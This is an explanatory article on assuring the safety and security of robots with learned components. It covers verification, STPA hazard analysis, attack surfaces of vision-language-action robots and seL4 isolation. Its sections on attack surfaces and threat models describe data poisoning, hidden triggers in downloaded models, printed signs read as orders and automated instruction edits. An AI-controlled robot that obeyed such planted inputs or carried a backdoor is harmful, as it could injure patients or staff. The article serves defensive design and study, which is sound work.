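# Assured autonomy for robots that learn: building in security, safe training and adversarial testing

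## What assured autonomy means for a robot that learns

Assured autonomy is an approach to designing robots and vehicles that contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Engineers produce evidence of safety and security while they design the machine, and update it for as long as the machine operates. The approach draws on safety engineering, computer security, control theory and machine learning. According to Purdue University's *Assured autonomy* (2023), the term had no commonly accepted definition.

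### Assurance and the activities behind it

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system works as intended despite faults, hazards and attacks. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) counts verification, validation and certification among the activities that provide it. To see how these differ, suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that carries medicines and linen along its corridors at up to one metre per second. Its makers have written one rule for it: stop at least half a metre from any person.

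Verification checks whether the robot meets its written requirements. If it must stay half a metre from patients, the makers might roll a dummy into its path a thousand times and measure the gap. Validation checks whether the requirements suit the real use. If nurses watching the robot on a ward notice that half a metre is too little for a patient who swings a drip stand around while turning, the robot fails validation even though it passed verification. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or a body acting for it, that the evidence satisfies a stated standard. It applies to a given version of the robot in a given operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, people and weather for which the makers claim safety. A hospital that sends the robot across an icy car park is using it outside that domain, so the certification doesn't apply there.

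Professions differ over what the evidence should cover. Rouff and Watkins (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Survey*, note that software engineers use "assurance" for the match between a program and its requirements, while security specialists use it for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The example hospital robot needs both, because a program that matches its requirements doesn't protect anyone if an outsider can replace it.

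### How a learning robot works

A mobile robot repeats the same loop many times a second:

1. Sensors such as cameras, laser scanners and wheel counters measure the surroundings and the robot's own motion.
2. Software combines the measurements into a state estimate: where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what stands nearby.
3. The policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next, computes a movement, for example "forward at 0.6 metres per second, slightly left".
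4. A controller, usually a short conventional program, converts that movement into motor commands and corrects them when a wheel slips or the load shifts.
5. The motors move the robot, which changes what the sensors measure.

Training can shape several of these steps. One neural network may pick out people in the camera image, another may choose the movement, and a third may predict how a heavy load lengthens the braking distance. The robot also runs a large amount of ordinary software (operating system, drivers, libraries), and most robots have a network link that the maker uses to monitor, repair and upgrade them.

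A vision-language-action model merges the second and third steps. This large neural network turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that nearly all such models share: a visual encoder that converts images into lists of numbers, a language model that combines those numbers with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the movement. In π0, a widely used example, the encoder has 400 million adjustable numbers, the language model 2 billion and the decoder 300 million (*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, 2026).

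Li and colleagues write the policy as a probability distribution, π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l). Given everything the robot has observed up to time t (written o_≤t) and the instruction l, the model assigns a probability to each possible movement a_t. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of these models learn by imitation: people steer a robot through a task many times, and the training procedure looks for the weights that minimise

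L(θ) = −E [ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) ],

where the average E runs over the recorded demonstrations. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the movements that the people made. Nothing in the formula refers to a person, a wall or a minimum distance. If the demonstrators always kept clear of patients, the model will probably do so too in similar corridors, but no term in the loss requires it.

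Models of this size are also slow. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a robot waited about 262 milliseconds between sending a request and receiving a "chunk" of 30 movement steps, then carried out the whole chunk as predicted. If the illustrative hospital robot did the same at 50 steps per second, its last step would be based on a camera image more than 0.8 seconds old. At one metre per second, it would have travelled more than 80 centimetres since the camera took that image. That is more than its half-metre rule allows for, so some faster component has to measure the gap.

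Designers can also split the model between the robot and a data centre. In Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the large part runs in the cloud and answers in under 160 milliseconds, while a small decoder on the robot turns its output into movements. Getting from image to movement takes about 250 milliseconds, but the robot still acts 50 times a second because each answer contains several steps. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a variant in which the cloud model plans from a delayed image and a small module on the robot corrects the plan using the current image. In both designs the network connection is part of the control loop, so an outage or a forged reply can change how the robot moves.

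None of this yet amounts to a robot that can do any job anywhere. After the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* described general-purpose robots as "still a long way off". For now, most robots that need assurance will do a few tasks in a known place, which makes them easier to assure.

### Where the term comes from

The term goes back to a research programme that DARPA (2017), the US military's advanced research agency, announced on 16 August of that year. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, argued that existing safety standards were developed for machines with a human operator and did not extend to systems that learn. One alternative was to compare the accident rate of self-driving vehicles on the road with that of human drivers. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for would-be contractors, Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that such a demonstration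 could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars.

The briefing also gives an example of the gap. Engineers know how to build a safety argument for an electronic brake that responds to a driver's pedal. That argument no longer holds when the same brake is connected to a camera, a neural network that detects obstacles and a control program that adapts as it learns.

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the public description of the programme, defines its approach, continual assurance, as assurance of safety and correct function that engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Neema accordingly separated evidence that holds outright from "conditional evidence", which depends on assumptions that monitors must check while the machine is running. For the illustrative hospital robot, a test result from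 well-lit corridors is conditional evidence. It supports the safety claim while the lights are on, which a brightness monitor can check.

One group of researchers was to build tools for design and verification, a second for monitoring and safe learning, and a third for assurance cases (structured safety arguments) that software could re-evaluate during operation. A fourth group supplied the vehicles. Neema's example targets for the last phase were to keep monitoring within 10% of the machine's computing resources and to cut the number of physical trials to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000. The first phase ended with demonstrations on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. In DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), Neema judged that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

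The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computing researchers set their agenda, then widened the term. It held workshops in October 2019 and February 2020 and a third meeting to discuss the draft findings. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, reported the outcome. They kept DARPA's central idea and proposed to replace "design, verify, and deploy" with "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design". To this they added matters that the programme had treated lightly or not at all:

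- Security became a necessary condition. A secure system, in their definition, behaves as designed even under attack, and a robot that an intruder can redirect offers no assurance of anything.
- On certification they described a circular problem: nobody should deploy autonomous systems widely without assurance, yet complete assurance requires wide deployment.
- They wanted designers to consider ethics and privacy from the outset.
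- Under regulation and governance they asked who is liable when a person and a machine share control and nobody can tell which of them was at fault.

Their first finding, that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance", goes too far. *Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, records that a panel at the first workshop had already pointed out that withholding autonomous systems also carries safety risks, citing an estimate of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable medical errors. How many of those deaths a machine could prevent is unknown, but demanding evidence that no robot can provide is not necessarily the safe choice.

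Some authors use "assured autonomy" more narrowly, to mean a capable controller, often a learned one, paired with a simple fallback that takes over when a command looks unsafe. Roboticists have long used such supervisory layers, and Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, borrow them for conversational systems. Humphrey and colleagues suggest a framework of this kind for when engineers cannot verify that the autonomous system is safe enough. In DARPA's wider sense, the fallback is one tool among several. It does not help if an attacker has rewritten it or if its sensor is broken.

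### Why older methods fail on learned components

Aviation has the most developed rules for safety-critical software, so the trouble showed up there early. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, testers measure code coverage, the share of the program that their tests have executed. This is informative in conventional software because a branch that no test has reached may contain a fault or serve no requirement.

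A neural network's code has hardly any branches. It multiplies and adds the same arrays of numbers for every input, so a single image runs all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage. That test shows almost nothing about whether the network will recognise a pedestrian in another image.

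In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100% code coverage on all 15 networks tested. The same inputs strongly activated at most 33.1% of the artificial neurons in any network, and only 2.5% to 3.9% in three driving networks. Later research weakened the case for replacing code coverage with this second measure, neuron coverage. As *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) recounts, testers can easily assemble a set of inputs that reaches full neuron coverage while trivial manipulations of the input still fool the network.

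Traceability also fails. DO-178C calls for links in both directions between each requirement, the design and the lines of code that fulfil it, so that an inspector can find out what any line is for. No one can do this for a weight. The illustrative hospital robot's half-metre rule cannot be located in particular weights among its 2.7 billion, and any one weight may affect thousands of unrelated situations. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE of the draft aviation standard for machine learning, gives as one reason for a new standard that a machine produces the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to functional needs.

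Sources disagree about how predictable a trained neural network is. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) treats neural networks as non-deterministic by design, so that repeating a test proves little. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs, and that the only difficulty is that its logic doesn't correspond to the requirements. They are right about networks with fixed weights and no random step. But in many vision-language-action models, the decoder starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. The same image can therefore lead to different movements, and a tester has to estimate how often each occurs.

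The older standards also assumed that a system stops changing once it is in service. Regulators have so far kept this assumption. The US Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting, and will start with the fixed ones. The draft standard of August 2025 covers only models that engineers train beforehand on labelled examples, excludes the two most critical classes of function, and leaves training by trial and error to a second issue. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but that August *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still called it "forthcoming". Freezing the weights keeps the evidence valid for longer, but the hospital where the robot works still changes. New flooring, new uniforms or the maker's next update can each undermine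 a test result from last year.

Christensen and colleagues also show how to avoid this problem when every correct answer is already known. Their networks produce advice for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and a very large table already lists the correct advice for every combination of inputs. They train a small network to reproduce at least 97% of the table, check every entry, and store the entries that the network gets wrong in a second, compact table that the program consults first. The combination gives the correct output for every entry in the original table. Nobody can write down all the correct answers for a robot with a camera, because one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

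### Accident, learned error and attack

A learning robot can cause harm through an accident, a learned error or a deliberate attack. An accident might happen because a brake wears out or a child runs from behind a door. A learned error is wrong behaviour that training left in the policy, such as treating a glass door as open space. In a deliberate attack, someone tries to make the robot crash, stop or leak information. Safety engineers traditionally handle accidents and security specialists handle attacks, but one source of harm often produces another.

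Topcu and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can make a learned model err. The attacker can poison the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, or show the finished model an image made to fool it. Li and colleagues add that robot models usually learn from demonstrations from mixed and sometimes unvetted sources, which gives an attacker many opportunities to poison the data. Attackers can also exploit flaws in ordinary software. Shrobe, who led the security panel at the first workshop, pointed to cars in which makers had connected the entertainment system to the controls to make remote maintenance easier, so that a flaw in one could affect the other.

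Accidents can trigger learned errors too. Suppose that a linen trolley knocks the hospital robot's camera a few degrees to one side. The camera still works and no alarm sounds, but every image now differs from those in training. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for vision-language-action models, changes to the scene or the view reduced safety far more than ordinary changes to the wording of the instruction. Weaker models also failed more dangerously, so a designer cannot count on a failing policy to stop the robot. Once a learned error is known, an attacker can trigger it deliberately, for example by hanging up another copy of a poster that makes the robot swerve.

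The gap in the draft aviation standard therefore matters beyond aviation. The standard sets out how to find and correct errors in learning but excludes information security, although poisoned training data is a problem of both kinds. The committee did not approve a group to study security until July 2025.

### When protection is added, and where it sits

"Built in" and "added later" can refer to when engineers add a protection or to where it sits. Engineers may add it during design or after the robot has gone into service. It may sit inside the learned policy, as part of its weights, or outside it, in separate software or hardware. A protection added at either time can sit in either place.

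| | Inside the learned policy | Outside the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Added during design | Training under safety constraints | A separate stop circuit; the correction table of Christensen and colleagues |
| Added after deployment | Retraining on cases that went wrong | A filter around the finished model; new isolation between existing computers |

Christensen and colleagues call their method "safety-by-design", and the label is accurate even though the correction table sits entirely outside the network. Ramnauth and colleagues also place their supervisor outside the model. Designers can change its rules without retraining the model, so it suits both new and existing systems.

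The location of a safety measure affects what engineers can prove about it, and its timing affects what they can still change. Engineers can inspect a stop circuit on its own, but a safety habit in a policy's weights raises all the difficulties of coverage and traceability. If the makers of the illustrative hospital robot plan the stop circuit from the start, they can choose brakes, sensor positions and top speed to suit it. A hospital that adds the same circuit two years later has to accept the brakes it bought. A trial that compares a safety-trained policy with one that relies on an external filter instead therefore tests location, and provides little evidence about whether starting early was worth the money.

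## Writing down the hazards and the attackers before design begins

Engineers need testable requirements to choose brakes, sensors and a top speed that suit one another. "The robot must be safe and secure" is not testable, because nobody could say which measurement would contradict it.

Suppose the makers of the illustrative hospital robot want it to travel faster than its original one metre per second. In the new design, a learned policy steers it at up to 1.5 metres per second. The brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and they start to act 0.2 seconds after a person comes into view. The robot receives its jobs and opens doors over the hospital's Wi-Fi, and the maker updates its software remotely. From speed v, with reaction delay t and braking a, the robot stops within a distance

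d = vt + v² / 2a.

Raising the top speed by half roughly doubles the stopping distance, from 0.7 metres to 1.43 metres. To stop half a metre from a patient who is standing still, the robot must detect the patient from 1.93 metres away. A patient walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second covers another 2 metres while the robot brakes, so it must detect that patient from almost 4 metres away. If the makers had already bought a sensor that detects people reliably only up to 3 metres, they would have to slow the robot down again.

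### From losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding such requirements. Nancy Leveson developed it because many accidents happen without any part breaking. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which covers a robot for breast screening, describes STPA's target as unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. For example, if the illustrative robot stops for a patient in a fire doorway, and the door waits for the doorway to clear, both are working correctly but the fire door stays open.

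The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes an analysis with four steps. In the first, stakeholders list the losses they will not accept, such as injury, damage, leaked information or a failed mission. Analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A state counts as a hazard only if designers have some control over it. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind is not, because designers cannot control it.

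"The robot moves within half a metre of a person" belongs in the list of hazards because worn brakes, a bad policy or a careless technician could each cause it. "Brake failure" is one of those causes, so it is left out. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and to avoid the word "unsafe" in them, since the list is supposed to define that word.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the robot must be stationary whenever a person is within half a metre". This is better than the makers' first wording, "stop at least half a metre from any person", which a parked robot would break whenever a patient walked up to it. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Neither kind should specify a solution, because a requirement such as "the robot must carry a laser scanner" could rule out something better.

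The second step is to draw a control diagram that shows each controller, the commands it gives, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. A controller acts on its beliefs about the process, which can be wrong, as when a driver thinks the car is in Park but it is in Reverse. In the illustrative hospital, a nurse sends jobs to a dispatch server, the server sends destinations to the policy, and the policy sends movement commands to the motor controller.

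In the third step, analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

- **Nobody gives it.** The policy sends no stop command when a patient steps into its path.
- **A controller gives it in the wrong situation.** The policy stops the robot in a fire doorway during an evacuation.
- **It comes too early, too late or out of order.** A stop command that arrives half a second late lets the robot travel another 75 centimetres at top speed.
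- **It ends too soon or lasts too long.** The motor controller releases the brakes while the robot is still on a ramp.

A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because an aircraft's automatic braking is necessary during landing but dangerous during take-off. Analysts must keep an entry even if another safeguard would probably catch the error, because STPA is a worst-case method and in the worst case that safeguard fails too.

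In the fourth step, engineers work out how each unsafe command could arise, for instance through false feedback, a design error or a missing requirement. They also work out why the machine might fail to carry out a good command. They then turn these explanations into further requirements and test cases.

A learned policy lacks traceability, which complicates the later steps. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore train the policy as a whole and analyse it by phases of the mission. Their example is a drone that delivers packages in a forest at up to 15 metres per second. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and put the package within 0.5 metres of its target. They divide the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The method calls for simulating winds of up to 40 miles per hour, sensor delays of up to five frames and the loss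 of up to half the field of view to find which conditions lead to failure.

The results set limits on where the drone may fly and show what to change in training. They aren't a guarantee, as Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge, and people still have to interpret them. The method also needs a trained policy to experiment on. A team can write down losses, hazards and commands before design begins, but for a learned component it has to return to the fourth step after training.

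### Constraints for a neural network in formation flight

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network steers one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with another flown by a human pilot. Its commands first pass through run-time assurance, which here means software that alters any command that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of its permitted airspace. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if the wingman exceeds limits on values such as speed or roll angle.

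The team listed five kinds of loss and six hazards, each with its constraint. One hazard is a failure to store the flight data, because the pilots would then have to repeat the flight and take its risks again. The analysts then worked through the signals between the parts of the system. For the run-time assurance software, this led to requirements such as these:

- If the network sends nothing, the software works with the network's last command. If no command ever arrived, it assumes that the aircraft will continue its present manoeuvre.
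- The software must finish its calculation within its share of each control cycle, and it must use the same clock as the components around it.
- If it cannot find a safe command, it alerts the pilot.
- Before anyone switches it back on in mid-flight, the interface must check whether the aircraft is already too close or outside the permitted airspace, and warn the crew.

The last of these shows the strength of the method. A search for failed parts would probably miss the danger of a pilot turning a working safety system off and on again, because no part has failed.

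Hobbs and colleagues also separated hard limits from "soft" ones and assigned each constraint to training, to software or to a person. One soft limit is that, within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. The network learns this through penalties in training. The run-time software does not enforce it, and the team requires that the safety pilot know that.

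Some of the requirements are not yet testable. For example, the software "shall only activate when necessary", but the team left the acceptable rates of missed and needless interventions to be set during design. The study shows that STPA can produce detailed run-time requirements for a neural network, but because the flight was hypothetical, it does not show how much safer those requirements make the network.

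### The same steps with an attacker

Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the test would take place with "no adversarial interactions". Yet their list of common causes includes a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft, which they link to all six hazards. The assumption is defensible for a first test over a military range with a safety pilot on board, but it becomes an error if the same requirements are applied unchanged to an operational aircraft. The run-time software relies on position reports from the lead aircraft and checks whether they are reasonable. That check can catch a broken sensor that reports an impossible jump, but it can miss a plausible false position sent by an attacker.

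STPA needs little change to cover an attacker. Young and Leveson extended it to security under the name STPA-Sec, as *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) recounts. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the control diagram and the list of unsafe commands stay the same whether the subject is safety, security or privacy. An attacker affects the first step, which may now include losses such as leaked patient records, and the fourth, which adds malice to the possible causes. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes using STPA this way to trace threats through hardware, software and human operators.

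In the example robot, a missing stop command could come from an accident (dust on a sensor), a learned error (treating a patient in a wheelchair as furniture) or an attack (an altered update). The same constraint applies in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

### Where an attack enters

STPA does not provide a list of the ways into a learning robot. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, compiled one from 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to 15 August 2026. They begin with the loop that leads from an instruction to a physical effect:

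(u, m_t, o_t) → s_t → h_t → p_t → a_t → r_{t+1} → x_{t+1}.

Here u is the user's task, m the stored context, o the sensor readings, s the state estimate, h the internal reasoning, p the plan, a the action, r the state of the robot's body and x the state of its surroundings. A vision-language-action model may not expose the estimate, the reasoning or the plan, in which case nobody can inspect them separately. A trust boundary lies wherever information passes into a part of the system with more authority over what the robot does.

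Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first trust boundary it breaks, and record the technique, the path through the system and the final effect separately. Suppose someone tapes up a sign reading "Ward closed, leave medicines here". The illustrative robot reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as an order, so engineers must limit what a sign can command. If someone instead puts up a pattern that makes the camera miss a patient, the sensor reading fails first, and engineers must make perception more robust. Classifying by outcome would group these attacks together even though they need different defences.

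The rule gives twelve attack surfaces in five layers. The table's examples are illustrative, and the counts come from Liu and colleagues. One record can cover several surfaces.

| Layer | Attack surface | Example on the hospital robot | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, data and components | A downloaded model has a hidden trigger | 16 | 12 |
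| External information | User instructions | Someone with a ward login sends a harmful order | 15 | 8 |
| | Context and memory | A false note in its history marks a room as empty | 2 | 2 |
| | Meaning of things in the scene | A printed sign gives an order | 10 | 5 |
| | Perception and sensors | A wall pattern hides a patient | 29 | 20 |
| | World state and location | A forged position puts it in another corridor | 4 | 8 |
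| Cognition and decision | Reasoning and internal representations | An image corrupts the model's reasoning steps | 12 | 10 |
| | Plans and goals | An intruder changes the order of deliveries | 17 | 22 |
| | Actions, code and tools | An intruder alters the speed in a movement command | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network and outside services | A forged message arrives over Wi-Fi | 6 | 2 |
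| | Other robots | A hijacked cleaning robot reports a clear path | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution | Execution and availability | Someone keeps triggering the safety stop | 5 | 18 |

Attack research concentrates on the images that go into the model and the movements that come out. Three quarters of the defences cover the action interface. Liu and colleagues attribute this to engineers distrusting the model and so placing a last barrier in front of the motors. Such a barrier can reject a dangerous movement but may let through a normal-looking one based on a forged position.

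Memory has two attack records and two defence records, and networks have six and two. Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers measure academic attention, not how often real attacks happen. The counts are affected by the popularity of vision-language-action models, by how comparatively easy it is to score experiments on images and movements, and by the way Liu and colleagues chose papers. Only three of the 61 defence records come from the tier for general systems work, so the two network defences leave out most of what a robot maker can borrow from ordinary computer security. For the illustrative robot, with its Wi-Fi and remote updates, the network deserves far more attention than its share of the table suggests.

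In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had reviewed 96 papers two months earlier and sorted them into four nested layers: the model, the robot, the supporting ecosystem and governance. They too assign each risk to the place where it enters, but the two reviews can place the same attack differently. Liu and colleagues file CHAI, an attack that uses misleading signs, under the meaning of things in the scene, whereas Gong and colleagues file it under the model. A manufacturer who followed Gong and colleagues' scheme might leave the problem to the people who train the model, although someone also has to decide what authority a sign should have.

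The older review is better on privacy, which Liu and colleagues mostly leave aside. For example, Gong and colleagues describe how Sami and colleagues recovered spoken digits from the vibrations in a robot vacuum's laser readings. A hospital would therefore have reason to protect the robot's raw laser data as carefully as its camera images.

### How capable an attacker to assume

A threat model also states what the attacker knows and can reach. Gong and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: none at all, the ability to send inputs and watch the outputs, knowledge of some of the internals, and possession of the model's weights and training data. Liu and colleagues add people who can reach the network or its passwords, and count physical proximity separately. An attacker can put a misleading sign on a wall along the robot's route without access to any computer.

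AI systems now find and exploit software flaws cheaply, so it is hard to defend setting aside attacks that require rare skill, as designers have often done. Attacks on the robot's model can also be automated. In a 2026 evaluation called SABER, which both reviews cover, an automated attacker that could not see inside the models changed the movements they produced by making small, plausible edits to their instructions.

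However, AI does not give an attacker a maintenance key or access to the corridor. The makers of the illustrative robot could therefore assume that every attacker is skilled and classify attackers by access. A visitor can hang up paper and stand in the robot's way. Someone in the car park can transmit on the Wi-Fi frequencies, a member of staff has a network login, and an intruder at the maker may be able to send updates. The makers could also assume that an attacker already controls one of the less critical computers, as DARPA assumed in trials with an uncrewed helicopter.

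These assumptions make the list of feasible attacks longer than a small company can deal with. Because STPA links each attack to a loss, the company can start with attacks that could injure someone and leave those that would only delay deliveries until last.

### Requirements for the delivery robot

Five requirements for the illustrative robot follow from all this:

| Requirement | Hazard | Attacker | Proposed test |
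|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is stationary whenever a person is within 0.5 m. | It moves close to a person. | A visitor with a pattern that hides people from the camera | Move a dummy towards it 1,000 times at 1.2 m/s, then repeat with patterns that testers design to hide the dummy. |
| 2. It can always stop 0.5 m short of the nearest spot where a person could be out of sight. | It reaches a doorway too fast to stop for someone stepping out. | A member of staff who alters the stored map | Delete doorways from the map and measure its speed as it passes them. |
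| 3. If the Wi-Fi is lost, delayed or forged, it still meets requirements 1 and 2, and leaves any doorway within 30 seconds. | It moves on false commands or blocks an exit. | A person in the car park with a transmitter | Cut, delay and replay messages at random moments in 500 journeys. |
| 4. It runs only software that the maker has released and the hospital has accepted. | It operates with behaviour that nobody has checked. | An intruder with a stolen login at the maker | Offer it altered, outdated and unsigned updates, and check that it refuses them all. |
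| 5. It sends no camera images or raw laser readings outside the hospital. | Patient information leaves the building. | A support engineer with remote access | Request the data from a support account, and search a week of decrypted outgoing traffic. |

The second requirement implies a speed limit. If a doorway hides people until they are 1.2 metres away, the robot has 0.7 metres in which to stop, so it must pass at no more than 1 metre per second. The third requirement avoids the simpler rule "if in doubt, stop" because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, an immediate stop can itself be hazardous, for instance when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

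Accident tests and attack tests also support different conclusions. If 1,000 independent approaches by the dummy produce no breach, the makers can be 95% confident that the robot fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such approaches. They can't claim this for attacks, because an attacker looks for a pattern that works rather than picking one at random. So for an attack test, the makers should state how long the testers searched and what access they had.

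These figures hold only within the operating domain, and "hospital corridors" is too vague a description of it. If a wet floor halves the braking, the stopping distance at top speed grows from 1.43 to 2.55 metres. The description has to cover floors, slopes, loads and lighting, with numbers where possible. Abeywickrama and colleagues reported on a 2024 workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies gave talks. Participants concluded that the description of the operating domain and its boundaries must be complete and correct. They also wanted the earliest version of a safety case to include both hazard analysis and security analysis.

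The makers can name attackers in a document and still assume that one component is safe from them. Gong and colleagues found that many protections assume a trustworthy monitor or authenticated parts, while real robots combine models, tools and remote services from several suppliers. The second requirement, for instance, gives little protection if the robot measures its speed with software that the attacker can also change. The makers could write each assumption beside the requirement that depends on it and name who has to keep it true.

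### When safety and security requirements conflict

Requirements can contradict one another, especially when separate teams write them. Suppose the illustrative robot collects medicines from a pharmacy with an electric lock. The safety team requires the door to unlock when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails, so that nobody is trapped inside. The security team requires it to stay locked when the power fails, so that nobody can steal drugs by cutting a cable. Each rule is sensible and testable, but no door can satisfy both. If the safety team's rule is adopted, a thief can open the door by setting off the fire alarm.

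*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes how Pereira and colleagues combined STPA with a US government framework for assessing security risks so that software could detect such conflicts by comparing constraints in pairs. The comparison is feasible because both teams state their constraints in the same form. Somebody still has to resolve the conflict, and going back to the losses helps. The safety team needs people to be able to get out, while the security team needs to keep thieves out. The door can do both if it has a mechanical inside handle that always opens it and an outside lock that holds without power. Firefighters will then need a key, which becomes another requirement.

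## Separating the software that must not fail from the rest

The hospital robot in the example can stop in time for people it cannot yet see only if attackers cannot alter the software that measures its speed. Engineers cannot guarantee that on an ordinary computer. Operating systems such as Linux contain tens of millions of lines of code, and programmers tend to leave one to three faults in every thousand lines. Heiser (2026) concludes in *seL4* that such systems have thousands of faults, and cites a public list showing about ten critical Linux exploits a year. Much of an operating system's code runs with full control of the machine, so a flaw in a camera driver can expose the speed measurement, the encryption keys and everything else in memory.

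Engineers isolate parts of the software by dividing it into compartments and deciding in advance which compartments may communicate. An attacker who takes over one compartment can then misuse only the rights that compartment already had. Safety then depends on the trusted computing base, which is the software and hardware that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. People can check a small base far more thoroughly than a large one.

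### A kernel small enough to prove correct

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the processor directly. A microkernel contains only the essentials and leaves drivers, file systems and network software to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers wrote a precise specification of its behaviour and a computer-checked mathematical proof that the C code always follows it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes this proof and how to build vehicles on seL4. For some processors, a further proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

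Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they do. A capability refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and grants rights over it, such as reading or sending. A program without a capability for the motor channel cannot send anything to the motors.

Most operating systems instead keep a list of who may use each object, which allows what Heiser calls a confused deputy attack. Suppose a logging program on the illustrative robot may write to any file. A hijacked program could then use it to write a log entry into the file that holds the speed limit. The operating system would allow this because the logging program has permission to write there. With capabilities, the hijacked program would have to supply its own capability for the speed-limit file, and it has none.

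Two proved properties make this useful to a robot maker. Let P be the designers' access policy, a list of the rights that each component has over the others, and let auth(s) be the rights that the components actually hold when the system is in state s. Authority confinement means that

auth(s) ⊆ P for every state s that the system can reach.

No component gains a right that is missing from the list, however long the robot runs. Integrity means that a component can change only the data that P allows it to change. If component A's only right is to send messages to component B, then outside itself A can change only B's message buffer and B's running state, for example by waking B up. A third property, confidentiality, stops a component from obtaining another's data without permission.

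### Where the proofs stop

The proofs hold only if their assumptions do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, or an attacker who overheats or overclocks the chip, can invalidate any of the guarantees.

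The proofs also don't cover timing channels. Two programs on one processor share caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. One program can infer what the other has been doing by measuring how long its own work takes. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that an operating system can prevent this only if the processor lets it clear or divide all the shared parts. In earlier tests, x86 and Arm processors lacked some of the necessary instructions. Sison's group now has an experimental RISC-V processor that provides them, but the proof is unfinished. Timing channels can threaten a robot's safety as well as its secrets, because an attacker who infers an encryption key this way can then send commands.

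In March 2026 the proofs still covered only a single processor core, according to Heiser, and not the newer version of the kernel that limits how much processor time each program gets. seL4's release notes for version 16 (2026), published in July, report a correctness proof for that newer kernel on 64-bit RISC-V. They also report two critical flaws. The first let a program with enough rights crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors, because the kernel did not check whether memory was still in use before doing cache maintenance on it. This flaw affected even configurations with a proof, since it was in an operation that the proofs assume to be correct. The second flaw, in a configuration that nobody had verified, let a malicious virtual machine and the program that manages it together run their own code in the kernel on certain x86 machines. A maker who chooses seL4 for its proofs therefore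 has to check that they apply to the exact processor and settings in the robot.

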